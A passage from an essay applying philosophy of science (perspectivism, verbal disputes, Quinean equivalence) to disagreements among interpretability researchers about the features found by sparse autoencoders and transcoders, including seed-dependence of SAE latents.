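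Giere would probably not have said this. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought scientists should judge a model by whether it is similar enough to its target for their purposes. C is similar enough to the layer for someone who only studies surnames, and not for someone who needs to predict the layer's output on every input. This is a sensible way to choose a transcoder, but once the researcher has specified the inputs and the tolerance, whether C is similar enough has the same answer for everyone.

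Perspectivism is more plausible for lists of features than for outputs. Potochnik, reviewing Massimi's book *Perspectival Realism* (2022), suggests that a pluralist may think some questions about what exists have answers only relative to assumptions and purposes. She cites a study of behavioural science in which each field defined aggression differently. If features are like this, there is no fact about how many features the two-neuron layer has until someone says what counts as a feature. The claims "one feature" and "two features" would then both be incomplete, but C's output on (1, −1) would still be wrong.

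### Models of what might be the case

Massimi (2018), in *Perspectival modeling*, defends a different kind of perspectivism. She argues that inconsistent models threaten realism only if each model is supposed to match essential properties of the thing it represents. Some models are instead meant to describe what might be the case so that scientists can test it.

In Massimi's main example, physicists on the ATLAS experiment at the Large Hadron Collider were looking for supersymmetric particles, which are hypothetical partners of the known particles. The version of the theory they used has 19 adjustable numbers, too many to try every combination, so they started with 500 million combinations and chose 310,327 to study. Each describes a possible set of particles, and the descriptions contradict each other. In one, a partner of the Higgs boson has a mass of 2,800 GeV (a unit physicists use for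 particle masses), and in another its mass is 4,000 GeV. Nobody claims both are true. The physicists use the collider's data to rule out as many possibilities as they can, and Massimi counts this as progress even if they rule out all of them.

Someone might object that these are only different settings of one theory, not different perspectives. Massimi replies that the settings still give incompatible descriptions of the same particle. The objection would also apply to B and C, which are both transcoders with different weights.

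On Massimi's account, a researcher who has only the surname data should treat B and C as possible descriptions of the layer. "The layer might work like B" and "the layer might work like C" are compatible. She can then look for inputs that would rule one out. If we again leave out constant offsets, the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1) rule out C and every other transcoder with a single latent. The layer writes v on the first two, so the latent must give x₁ and x₂ equal weight. Its activation on (1, −1) is then zero, but the layer writes v on that input too.

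Similarly, the SAE's code for the output a + b in the three-neuron layer is one possible account of what the layer added, and a researcher needs the layer's input to check it.

These possibilities conflict again when someone claims that one is actual. *Why integrative pluralism?* makes this distinction about the division of labour in insect colonies. Models of causes that might contribute to it are compatible, but there is only one true integrated explanation for honeybees and one for leaf-cutting ants, so explanations of a specific case compete. Likewise, some layers may work like B and others like C, but no single layer can match both on every input.

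### Models that contradict each other

The philosopher Margaret Morrison argued in 2011 that some successful models of the same thing contradict each other, as when the liquid-drop model treats an atomic nucleus as a classical object and the shell model treats it as a quantum one. In her view, calling such models different perspectives is only "a re-branded version of instrumentalism", the view that models are useful tools and not true descriptions. Physicists know that the nucleus is a quantum object, so the liquid-drop model's successful predictions don't make its picture of the nucleus true.

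Morrison doesn't think that all apparently inconsistent models are like this. Massimi quotes her as saying that perspectival models are often "complementary rather than contradictory". On her approach, we should ask whether we can read two models literally at the same time. We can do this with A and B, but not with B and C if both describe the layer on all inputs. C then resembles the liquid-drop model, because it predicts the layer's output perfectly on the surname data but is wrong about how the layer works. A researcher could still use C for surnames, as long as she doesn't take it literally.

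The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Morrison assumes the nucleus has definite properties whatever model we use, which Giere probably wouldn't accept. For a neural network the assumption is much safer, at least about what a layer computes, because researchers have the layer's weights and can calculate its output on any input. Morrison's argument doesn't settle whether the network also has a definite list of features.

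Contradictory models can both be worth keeping. *Scientific Pluralism Reconsidered* describes the "pluralist stance", on which scientists may have good reason to use two models even if the models distort the same aspects of something in different ways. This could well apply to two imperfect transcoders for one layer. But a good reason to use both transcoders wouldn't make their conflicting predictions both true.

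### "According to the transcoder"

Anyone can remove a conflict by adding "according to" to each claim. C's researcher can say "according to C, the layer writes nothing on (1, −1)", B's researcher can say "according to B, the layer writes v on (1, −1)", and both statements are true. But this works for any two claims, however bad the evidence for them. Claims taken from a transcoder trained on randomly shuffled inputs and outputs would also become true if they began with "according to this transcoder".

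Adding "according to C" removes the claim about the network along with the conflict. "According to C, the layer writes nothing on (1, −1)" depends only on C's weights, so it would still be true if we kept C and replaced the layer with one that writes 5v on (1, −1). No change to the layer could make it false, so we learn nothing about the layer from it. By contrast, "on inputs with no negative entry, the layer writes (x₁ + x₂)·v" is false of many possible layers, so we do learn something about this one.

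C's researcher might reply that C's outputs are evidence about the layer because C was trained on it. That is true, but they are evidence for the claim without the added words. If she offers C's output as a reason to think that the layer writes nothing on (1, −1), she again contradicts B's researcher.

Some statements that mention a method are still about the network. Chakravartty argues that how a system makes a detector respond is a fact about the system that holds from every perspective. An SAE is like a detector attached to the layer's output. The statement "A's latent has an activation of 2 on (1, 1)" is about the layer, because it would be false if the layer wrote something else there. C's latent also has an activation of 2 on (1, 1), but C reads x, so its activation would be the same whatever the layer wrote. We can learn about the layer from C only if C's output matches the layer's.

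Chakravartty's account leaves room for the trivial move. The conditions in his what-questions can include the model and the scientist's goals, so "what is the layer like when we model it with C, as opposed to B?" seems to qualify. He probably wouldn't want to allow this, since he thinks dispositions belong to the system itself. Spehrs (2021), in *Dispositional Realism, Conflicting Models and Contrastive Explanation*, argues that Chakravartty's approach needs a more detailed account of dispositions and a theory of explanatory relevance. Such a theory would have to specify which differences in conditions count, and exclude a mere change of dictionary.

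### What a change of question needs

A change of question is legitimate only if the researcher can state the contrast without mentioning her method and the other researcher can accept the answer without giving up her own claim about the network.

The first condition depends on how the researcher describes the contrast. C matches the layer on exactly those inputs whose two entries don't have opposite signs. C's researcher could say that C is right on all inputs where it agrees with the layer, but that is true of any transcoder. She could instead say that C is right wherever the entries don't have opposite signs, which someone could test. Both descriptions pick out the same inputs, but we can use only the second to decide when to trust C. A researcher who reports her transcoder's accuracy only on the tokens it reconstructs well is making the first kind of claim.

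The second condition doesn't require the other researcher to find the question interesting. Khalifa argues in *Contrastive explanations as social accounts* that a community's controversies and background assumptions help determine which contrasts are suitable, and that explaining something means replying to an objection. A reply fails if it relies on a standard that only one side accepts. In other work, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Massimi argues similarly that standards such as precision must apply across perspectives, even though physicists now demand more precision than Newton could, because otherwise each perspective would license its own truth. For transcoders, the error on an agreed set of inputs is a standard that both sides can check.

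The table applies the two conditions to four questions about the two-neuron layer. In each case, the other party is B's researcher.

| Question | Answer | Can we state the contrast without the method? | Can B's researcher accept the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why does rebuilding this output take v and not a perpendicular direction? | A: the output lies along v | Yes | Yes |
| What does the layer do on non-negative inputs, as opposed to others? | C: it writes the sum of the entries along v | Yes | Yes |
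| Which inputs make the layer write something, and which don't? | C: those with a positive sum do, and the others don't | Yes | No |
| What does the layer do according to C, as opposed to B? | C: it writes nothing on (1, −1) | No | Yes |

The answers to the first two questions are compatible with B's. On the third question, B's researcher says that any input with a positive entry makes the layer write something, so she and C's researcher really disagree. The fourth answer is acceptable only because it isn't about the layer.

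Even a legitimate change of question can't make an earlier false claim true. If a test like the one on Korznikov's story model refutes a researcher's claim about which vectors a layer adds, she can switch to a question that her SAE does answer, but she has then withdrawn her first claim and should say so. Ross (2025), in a thesis on scientific pluralism, asks when differences between approaches become conflicts that researchers need to resolve. He argues that science owes its success to friction between approaches and to striving for truth, rather than to having many approaches. There would be no such friction if researchers could always avoid a refutation by quietly changing the question.

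## Merely verbal disagreement about features

Two researchers can agree on every fact about a layer and still argue because they use a word like "feature" differently. A well-known example comes from the philosopher William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel moves round the trunk, so that the trunk always stays between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but not if it means being in front of it, then to its right, then behind it, then to its left. Once people distinguish the two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

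### Three accounts of a verbal dispute

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), calls a dispute over a sentence verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some expression in the sentence means. It is *merely* verbal if, in addition, nothing important depends on the word. A dispute over whether a killing counts as "murder" can be verbal without being merely verbal, because the answer can matter a great deal in court.

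Hirsch (2005), in *Physical-Object Ontology, Verbal Disputes, and Common Sense*, counts a dispute as verbal if each side would be speaking the truth in the language of a community that talked as that side does. A woman he knows insisted that a drinking glass is a kind of cup. Hirsch imagines a community that speaks English as we do, except that everyone agrees with her. It is sensible to interpret "cup" as their word for any drinking vessel, so what they say is true in their language. Hirsch relies here on the principle of charity, the principle that an interpreter should, other things being equal, prefer a reading that makes most of a community's shared statements true or at least reasonable.

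A charitable interpreter can still conclude that a speaker is wrong. Another friend of Hirsch's claims that a ball thrown into the air hits the ground much faster than it left the hand. He would take this back after seeing the right experiment, and so would a community of people like him. An interpreter should therefore conclude that they are wrong about balls, rather than that they mean something unusual by "faster".

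According to *Merely Verbal Disputes* (Jenkins 2013), two people have a merely verbal dispute when they sincerely seem to disagree but don't disagree about the subject matter, and only seem to because they use some relevant part of the language differently. Knoll reports wide agreement on the core of this account, but the account doesn't settle how to identify the subject matter, which is most of the difficulty with features. Two researchers who disagree about "the layer's features" may not have settled whether they are discussing its outputs, its neurons or their own dictionaries.

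*Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* (Cohnitz 2020) discusses an example by Balcerak Jackson on which all three accounts give the right answer. An American says that more than seven billion people live on earth. A German who speaks English denies it, because he thinks that "billion" means the same as the German "Billion", which is a trillion. He intends to speak ordinary English, so what he says is false, but he isn't wrong about the world's population.

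The accounts also differ on other cases. Suppose someone says "Sue lied" because she thinks any false statement is a lie, though she would change her mind if she thought about what lying is. Chalmers counts her dispute with a more careful speaker as verbal. He argues that Hirsch's criterion does not, because her mistake doesn't come from relying on other speakers, so moving her to a community of people like herself makes no difference. Cohnitz objects that Chalmers's account requires speakers to have beliefs about what their words mean, whereas children seem to use words competently before they can make judgements about meaning. Chalmers anticipated such doubts and offers a rougher test: if the parties were reasonable and agreed on the word's meaning, would they agree on the sentence?

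Hirsch's point about the ball is the most practical idea here for disputes about features. Each researcher can say which experimental result would make her withdraw her claim. If C's researcher would withdraw "the layer writes nothing on (1, −1)" after running the layer, her dispute with B's researcher was about the layer.

### Banning the word

People often can't define the words they use, so Chalmers proposes the method of elimination, which doesn't depend on definitions. For a dispute over a sentence S that contains a suspect word T, the method has three steps.

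1. Ban T, along with its undisputed synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence S′, in the words that remain, that the parties still disagree about. Their disagreement over S′ has to be part of the original one. Roughly, if they came to agree that S′ is true, they would agree that S is true, and likewise if they came to agree that both are false.
3. Judge. If there is such a sentence, the dispute was not wholly verbal, and the parties can argue about S′ instead. If there is none, the dispute was verbal, unless the ban has left them with too few words to state it.

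Astronomers who argue over whether Pluto is a planet agree about its size, orbit and neighbours, so without the word "planet" it is hard to find anything about Pluto itself that they dispute. They may disagree about how scientists ought to use astronomical terms, but Chalmers doesn't count that as an S′, because it bears on Pluto only through the word "planet". If it is unclear whether a dispute over S′ is itself verbal, the parties can repeat the procedure on the words in S′.

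When the argument is over a question such as "what is freedom?", Chalmers suggests replacing the word with two new ones, "freedom₁" and "freedom₂", each defined the way one side defines "freedom". The parties then check whether they still disagree about anything that involves freedom₁ or freedom₂. They may, for example, disagree about which of the two moral responsibility requires.

Two people can really disagree about a sentence while another two disagree about it only verbally, depending on what else each pair agrees about. A dispute can also be partly verbal, and people can appear to agree only because they mean different things by the same words.

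### Four meanings of "feature"

Interpretability researchers use "feature" in at least four ways. The table applies each of them to the two-neuron layer.

| What "feature" means | Example in the two-neuron layer | How many are there? |
|---|---|---|
| A property of the input, whether or not the network uses it | The word looks like a Polish surname | No definite number, since a word also has a length, a first letter and so on |
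| A direction in activation space | v | One is enough for the outputs |
| A latent of a dictionary | The latent in B that reads x₁ | One in A, two in B, one in C, two in B* |
| A unit that the network computes with | The neuron that reads x₁ | Two, if neurons are the units |

Someone who says that the layer has one feature and someone who says that it has two may both be reading this table correctly. Two people may also give the same number while counting different things. For example, two researchers may both report that the layer has two features, when one means the neurons and the other means the sum part and the difference part into which the layer's first weight matrix can be split.

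A single paper can mix all four senses of "feature". Shabalin and Piotrowski call a transcoder's latents "features", count each neuron as two features (one for its positive activations and one for its negative ones), and describe common two-word phrases as features that are individually rare. They also doubt whether the model itself represents those phrases, which brings in the fourth sense. The context usually makes the meaning clear, but a sentence such as "the layer has a feature for red" could have any of the four meanings.

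Researchers who ban "feature" tend to use "concept", "represents", "encodes" or "dedicated" instead. These words are ambiguous in the same ways, so the ban has to cover them too.

### One decomposition in two notations

B's researcher says that the Polish-surname feature has a strength of 2 on the input (2, 0), and B*'s researcher says that its strength is 1. Read literally, these statements conflict.

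Suppose the researchers stop using the words "feature" and "strength". They still agree that the latent in question is active exactly when x₁ is positive, that it adds 2v to the output on (2, 0), and that removing this contribution leaves nothing. Every statement about B can be translated into a statement about B* by halving the activations and doubling the written vectors, and the translation never changes what is claimed about the layer. B*'s researcher can still point out that her activations have a smaller sum. B's researcher accepts this, since it is a fact about the dictionaries and doesn't depend on what the layer does.

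The notation can still cause mistakes. Setting the Polish-surname latent to 1 adds v to the output in B and 2v in B*, so two people who both "steer with an activation of 1" will get different results. If both count a latent as active only when its activation is above 1, B's latent is active on (2, 0) and B*'s isn't. Researchers can avoid both problems by reporting the size of the vector that a latent adds to the output.

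The philosophers of science Barrett and Halvorson discuss a similar example from mathematics. A group is a set with an operation that behaves somewhat like addition on the whole numbers. One formulation of group theory names the element that changes nothing, which for addition is 0. Another names the operation that reverses an element, which for addition turns 5 into −5. The two formulations are not logically equivalent, because they use different vocabularies, but mathematicians treat them as the same theory. Each can define what the other names. B and B* are an easier case, because the definition is just multiplication by two.

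### Axes and diagonals

Suppose a layer simply passes on its input, a pair of numbers. On the input x = (3, 1), one researcher writes the output as a sum of pieces along the two axes, and another as a sum of pieces along the two diagonals:

(3, 1) = (3, 0) + (0, 1)

(3, 1) = (2, 2) + (1, −1)

The layer's features are the axes in the first decomposition and the diagonals in the second. If each is read as a complete list of the features, they can't both be correct, though both could be wrong.

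If the two researchers stop using the word "feature", it is difficult to find anything they disagree about. Both sums are correct, and both researchers agree that subtracting (3, 0) leaves (0, 1) and that subtracting (2, 2) leaves (1, −1). They can also convert one account into the other. If p and q are the strengths along the diagonals, so that the pieces are (p, p) and (q, −q), then x₁ = p + q and x₂ = p − q.

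Looking inside the layer doesn't help. Its weights form the identity matrix, which also splits both ways:

| | First part | Second part | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axes | (1, 0; 0, 0) | (0, 0; 0, 1) | (1, 0; 0, 1) |
| Diagonals | (½, ½; ½, ½) | (½, −½; −½, ½) | (1, 0; 0, 1) |

(A semicolon separates the rows of a matrix.) Any other pair of perpendicular directions would do as well.

The first researcher might argue that the axes give a sparser description, but that depends on which inputs are common in the data. An input such as (3, 0) has one nonzero component along the axes and two along the diagonals, while (2, 2) has two along the axes and one along the diagonals. The researchers can agree on which description is sparser once they have looked at the data, so if the layer is all there is to explain, their dispute is merely verbal.

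A merely verbal disagreement about features can become a substantive one if another layer follows. Suppose that layer applies ReLU to each entry of the vector, replacing negative entries with zero. A researcher can then check whether the layer's output for the whole vector equals the sum of its outputs for the pieces in a decomposition.

- For the axes, ReLU leaves (3, 0) and (0, 1) as they are, and they add up to (3, 1), which is the correct response.
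- For the diagonals, ReLU leaves (2, 2) as it is but turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), and these add up to (3, 2), which is wrong.

The next layer handles the axis pieces separately on every input, but not the diagonal pieces. Before doing the calculation, two researchers could disagree about whether the next layer responds to a set of pieces separately, and they could state that disagreement without the word "feature". If the second researcher meant that the next layer responds to the diagonals separately, she was wrong about the network. If she accepts the calculation and still prefers to call the diagonals "features", the remaining dispute is about the word.

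### "Red" in Gemma 3 4B

In the third case, which uses a real model, Shabalin and Piotrowski asked Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word for "red", and it correctly predicted "red". They examined layer 22 using both the layer's own neurons and the latents of a transcoder with 64 latents active at a time.

Three neurons stood out, and none was specific to red. Neuron 5039 responds to "red", "transparent", and words about visibility and appearance. Neuron 7405 responds to many colour words and to the word "color". Neuron 10102 responds to pieces of words that look or sound alike, such as "red", "ted" and "teddy". Removing neurons and tracing their connections showed that neurons 5039 and 7405 together produce an output that matters for predicting "red".

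Several of the transcoder's latents, by contrast, had "red" as the only word among their strongest activations. One of these latents closely copies neuron 10102. The other two don't copy any neuron, but the vectors they write are roughly weighted sums of a few neurons' output vectors:

| Latent | Approximate mixture of neurons | Similarity to the mixture | Similarity to neuron 5039 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
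| 28197 | 0.68 of 5039, 0.38 of 7405, 0.15 of 10100, 0.09 of 4137 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| 29081 | 0.49 of 5039, 0.40 of 7405, 0.21 of 10102, 0.18 of 10100 | 0.78 | 0.58 |

Neurons 10100 and 4137 respond to word beginnings such as "rid" and "rip" and to the letter R. The mixtures make sense as combinations of a neuron for "red or transparent", a neuron for colours, and a small spelling component.

A researcher who studies neurons might say "layer 22 has no feature for red", while one who studies this transcoder might say "it has at least two". Most of this dispute disappears if they avoid the words "feature", "dedicated" and "represents". Both would accept that none of the three neurons responds only to red, that two latents respond mostly or only to red, and that those latents' vectors are approximately mixtures of neurons the first researcher has already listed. Shabalin and Piotrowski took the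 inputs that most strongly activate neuron 5039 and found that the latents pick out clusters among them, with "red" in one cluster and words about appearance and visibility in another. So "neuron 5039 responds to red and transparent things" and "latent 29081 responds to red" are compatible statements about different objects.

In a second transcoder, from Google's Gemma Scope collection, the only latents that appeared in the traced circuit were related to the same three neurons. The latent corresponding to neuron 5039 mixes "red" and "transparent" just as the neuron does. Someone using that transcoder would probably have sided with the neuron researcher, so the dispute isn't simply between neurons and transcoders either.

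The two researchers may still disagree about what the later layers respond to. The neuron researcher may believe that they respond to neurons 5039 and 7405 separately, and that "red" only describes what the two have in common on this prompt. The transcoder researcher may believe that they respond to the particular mixture. If they do respond to the mixture, removing latent 28197's vector from the layer's output should damage the model's predictions about red things and leave its predictions about transparent things and other colours mostly unaffected. If they don't, removing it should do about as much damage as removing any other vector that overlaps with the two neurons to the same degree.

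Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't run this comparison, and they present the case as preliminary evidence that transcoders can separate meanings that neurons combine. The mixtures are also incomplete. A similarity of 0.85 means that about 28% of the squared length of latent 28197's vector lies outside the four neurons' mixture, and for latent 29081 the figure is about 39%. The remainder might be noise from training or small contributions from many more neurons. Until someone runs the experiment, the dispute is partly verbal and partly an open question about later layers.

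### Quine on renaming

In all three cases, sentences that conflicted turned out to be compatible after some translation. The philosopher W. V. Quine used this idea to explain when two theories are the same. Suppose someone takes a physics textbook and swaps the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout. The two books now make contradictory claims about "electrons", but nobody would call the new one a rival theory, since only the names have changed.

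In *On empirically equivalent systems of the world*, Quine (1975) holds that two formulations express the same theory if they are empirically equivalent, meaning that they fit the same possible observations, and if reinterpreting the terms of one can make it logically equivalent to the other. A single term can be replaced by a longer expression. For the layer that passes on its input, "the strength along the first axis" becomes "the sum of the strengths along the two diagonals".

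The order of the latents in a trained dictionary is arbitrary, so one researcher may report that latent 1 in her dictionary responds to Polish surnames while her colleague reports that latent 1 in his responds to English ones. Their statements conflict, but renumbering the latents in one report removes the conflict.

Renaming can't reconcile B with C if both describe the layer on all inputs. They fail the first condition, because B gives v on (1, −1) and C gives nothing. C's researcher could try to meet it by reinterpreting "nothing" as a name for v, but that would change the words both sides use to report what they observe. If those words can change too, any theory can be made to agree with any other, so the translation can change only the theory's own terms.

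### When subscripts hide a conflict

A critic could say that Chalmers's subscripts make it too easy for researchers to avoid contradicting each other. Each method and each new training run would get its own word, such as "feature-SAE" for whatever a sparse autoencoder finds or "feature-TC" for whatever a transcoder finds. No two reports could then conflict, because no two would contain the same word for "feature". Adding "according to the transcoder" had the same effect.

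The objection is a good one against anyone who stops after adding the subscripts, but that is only the first step. The parties still have to check whether they disagree about anything that involves both new terms. Suppose the first two neurons in the three-neuron layer produce the output a + b, which also lies along the third neuron's vector, c. An SAE researcher says "the feature-SAE present is c", and a transcoder researcher says "the features-TC present are a and b". These statements are compatible. To find out whether the researchers agree, we need to know what each predicts about things they can both measure in the network.

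| | SAE researcher, if she takes c to be what the layer added | Transcoder researcher | The layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | a + b | a + b | a + b |
| Active neurons | Third | First and second | First and second |
| Output after silencing the third neuron | 0 | a + b | a + b |

The conflict shows up only in the second and third rows. If the SAE researcher meant only that the output points along c, her statement was true, and she wouldn't make the predictions in her column. The subscript fits both readings, so it couldn't settle the disagreement.

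The shared vocabulary should consist of quantities that exist in the original network whichever dictionary someone trains: its inputs, neuron values, activation vectors, and outputs, and what happens to its outputs after a specified change. Latent activations don't qualify, as B and B* show. Even these words may need another round of elimination, since "silencing" a neuron can mean either zeroing or resampling it.

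### When no other words are left

Chalmers accepts one exception to the method of elimination, which he calls vocabulary exhaustion. If a language's only predicate were "tall", banning the word would leave speakers unable to state a real disagreement about someone's height. Finding no remaining disagreement is therefore evidence of a verbal dispute only if the remaining vocabulary is rich enough to express a real disagreement.

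Interpretability researchers often compare dictionaries with a small set of measures, so they can mistake a real disagreement for a verbal one. Someone who records only the two-neuron layer's outputs on surname data can't state any difference between B and C, and she might conclude that "one feature" and "two features" are two ways of saying the same thing. If she adds neuron values and interventions to her vocabulary, she can state the difference, since silencing one neuron on (1, 1) halves the output. Researchers can avoid this mistake by adding every kind of measurement they could make before judging that a disagreement is merely verbal.

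A realist can raise a harder version of the problem. Suppose two people agree, for all inputs, about every activation, every output and the effect of every intervention. The first person still says that the network *really* represents red, and the second denies it. The first claims that "really represents" can't be replaced by anything simpler.

Chalmers allows that some notions are bedrock, meaning that people can agree about everything else and still have a real disagreement about whether the notion applies. He thinks "ought" is one, because people can agree on all the non-moral facts about an action and still disagree about whether someone ought to do it. He treats "conscious" the same way. But he thinks few words qualify. If two people agree on everything else about an object and disagree only about whether it is a car, their dispute is verbal. For "semantic content" and "belief", which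 are closely related to "represents", he recommends asking which roles the thing is supposed to play and what plays each one. He says it matters little which of those things gets the name.

That recommendation suits "represents", because the people who use the word already associate it with roles. They expect that researchers can recover a represented concept from the activations, that later layers use it, and that changing it has predictable effects. Someone who says that the model really represents red would usually take it back if none of this held, just as Hirsch's friend would take back his claim about the ball. So experiments can test her claim, and she doesn't need a bedrock notion to express it.

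She could answer that there is still no agreed foundation. Chalmers admits that he has no conclusive argument against holists, who think that concepts form a connected web in which none is basic. But holists can accept the method of elimination and deny only that it ends at a special set of words. Researchers don't need it to end there to find out whether they disagree about layer 22.

The realist has a better defence, which is that her disagreement may depend on a further, substantive one. Hirsch thinks the dispute over whether tables exist in addition to particles arranged like tables is verbal. Dahlberg (2016), in *Diagnosing Verbal Disputes*, replies that such disputes rest on other disagreements, such as over what we need in order to explain how objects change over time, and that these look substantive. If so, the disputes that depend on them are substantive too.

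Something similar may be true of "really represents". A realist may think a network's real features explain why it handles inputs it never saw in training, and that an arbitrary mixture of neurons wouldn't. A pragmatist may think many different mixtures would explain this equally well. They can test their disagreement on "red" by taking the mixture that a latent picks out in the Russian prompt and checking whether it accounts for the model's answers to "rouge" and "rojo" better than other mixtures of the same neurons that fit the Russian prompt equally well.

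## Same target and same objective, different features

A difference in the target, the loss or the meaning of a word usually explains why two dictionaries differ. But two SAEs of the same kind, trained on the same layer with the same text and loss, can still differ because their training starts from different random weights. The computer generates these weights from a number called the seed, and changing the seed is enough to change many of the latents.

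### Two runs that differ only in the seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the output of an MLP layer in Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

They paired the latents using the Hungarian algorithm, which gives each latent in one dictionary its own partner in the other and maximizes the average cosine similarity of the pairs. They did this once for the vectors the latents read and once for the vectors the latents write. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. By this rule, the two runs shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,072 latents on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

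The unshared latents were harder to describe on average, but some had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model's description of it scored 0.87 out of 1 at predicting when it was active. The latent paired with it in the other run responded to fragments of longer words. A researcher with only the second run might have concluded that the layer does not represent Supreme Court citations.

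The overlap was smaller for dictionaries with more latents or more latents active at a time, and it grew with longer training. SAEs with a ReLU encoder and an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose attribute the variation to the loss function's many local minima, which are solutions that no small adjustment can improve, although a better solution may exist elsewhere.

### Unstable latents in a stable region

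Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2's residual stream, each with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active at a time. For each latent in one reference run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs had a latent with a similar decoder direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Of the reference run's latents, 52% were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

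Unstable latents were active less often than stable ones and tended to respond to surface patterns, such as fragments of words. Removing them did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing stable ones, even when four unstable latents were removed for every stable one. Longer training reduced the instability, but about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

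Individual unstable latents rarely reappeared in other runs, but they occupied nearly the same subspace in each run. The main directions of one run's unstable latents described a second run's unstable latents almost as well as the second run's own main directions did.

For example, suppose a layer's outputs are spread evenly around a circle of radius one, and an SAE has three latents, only one of which can be active at a time. Three directions 120° apart give the lowest possible error, about 0.29 on average. Rotating all three together doesn't change the error, so the seed decides the rotation. If one run's directions are turned by 60° from another's, each latent's closest counterpart has a cosine similarity of only 0.5. No latent then counts as shared, even though both dictionaries describe the same plane equally well.

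Gerasimov and colleagues also tested the idea on artificial data with 100 known features in a 32-dimensional space. They placed 20 of the features in a single plane and let the other 80 point in any direction. Runs with different seeds recovered those 80 almost every time, but a latent for one of the 20 in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

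### How much agreement is possible

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers have been too pessimistic about consistency between runs, and that the field should make it a standard test of an SAE. They pair the latents of two runs one to one and average the cosine similarities of the paired decoder vectors. For TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M, the average was 0.80.

| Study | Trained on | Latents | What the researchers measured | Result |
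|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M, MLP output | 32,768 | Share of latents with a close partner in one other run | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, MLP output | 131,072 | The same | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream | 16,384 | Average share of other runs in which a latent reappears | 75% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia 160M, residual stream | 16,384 | Average similarity of paired latents | 0.80 |

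These numbers aren't directly comparable, because the last is an average similarity and the others count latents above a threshold. Song and colleagues also chose the training settings that gave the highest agreement, so 0.80 is an achievable value rather than a typical one. The rarest latents had an average similarity of 0.51 to their partners, and the most frequent had 0.96.

Song and colleagues adapt a mathematical result: under three conditions, any two dictionaries that reconstruct the data perfectly are the same, apart from the order and scale of their latents. Every activation vector must be exactly a sum of k of the dictionary's vectors, different codes with k active latents must always give different activation vectors, and the data must contain enough combinations of active latents. Disagreement between two seeds therefore doesn't show that the network has no definite features.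 One of the conditions may fail, as the first does in the circle example, or training may have stopped short of a perfect reconstruction.

### Changing the size of the dictionary

Changing the number of latents also changes the list of features. Leask and colleagues found that smaller dictionaries miss information and that latents in larger ones split into parts. For example, a latent for "Einstein" split into "scientist", "Germany", "famous person" and other parts.

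In the earlier post *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask added latents from an SAE with 1,536 latents, one at a time, to an SAE with 768. Of the 657 latents with no close match in the smaller SAE, 628 reduced its reconstruction error, so they supplied information that it lacked. Of the 879 latents with a close match, 598 increased the error, because the smaller SAE already represented that information and adding it again made the reconstruction overshoot.

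### Counting the explanations of a small network

Retraining an SAE only samples the dictionaries that would do well on a test. The networks in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* were small enough to allow a much fuller count. In one case, the researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and then searched in two ways.

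The first search covered every subset of the network's neurons and connections and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. On average, there were 535.8 ways to read a circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activations, or about 45,500 across all the circuits. The second search started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps, including when the researchers altered those steps. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 different ways altogether.

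As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but going beyond about four gates didn't reduce it further. The researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones.

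These counts don't all represent conflicts. For example, a neuron that adds two inputs, each 0 or 1, has an activation of 0, 1 or 2. The neuron is an OR gate if we read any activation above ½ as "true", and an AND gate if we read any activation above 1½ as "true". Both descriptions are correct once we state the thresholds. They conflict if each researcher adds that hers is the only gate the network uses there.

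The paper suggests that researchers could accept any explanation that predicts and controls the network well enough for their purposes. If they want a single explanation, they need stricter tests, such as requiring it to account for all of the network's internal states and to justify leaving any component out. Preferring the simplest explanation wasn't enough to single one out in these experiments. The paper also suggests trusting an explanation more when it passes several different kinds of test. Researchers may still have to accept that evidence can't always determine which explanation is right. For example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different basic entities but make the same predictions.

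### Which claims the seeds put in conflict

Two runs, like any two dictionaries, don't contradict each other about whether a sparse code exists, which inputs activate their own latents, or what happens when a researcher removes a particular latent's vector from the layer's output.

The runs conflict if each researcher claims that her list is the network's features, because both are answering the same question. If 96 researchers each made this claim about a different one of Gerasimov and colleagues' dictionaries, at most one would be right. Nothing about the seeds favours any of them, so each researcher should give her own list a probability of no more than about 1 in 96. Picking the run with the lowest loss wouldn't show which list is right, since in the two-neuron example C had the same error as B and fewer active latents, but the wrong list.

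Researchers can respond by weakening the claim in one of three ways.

### Asserting only what recurs

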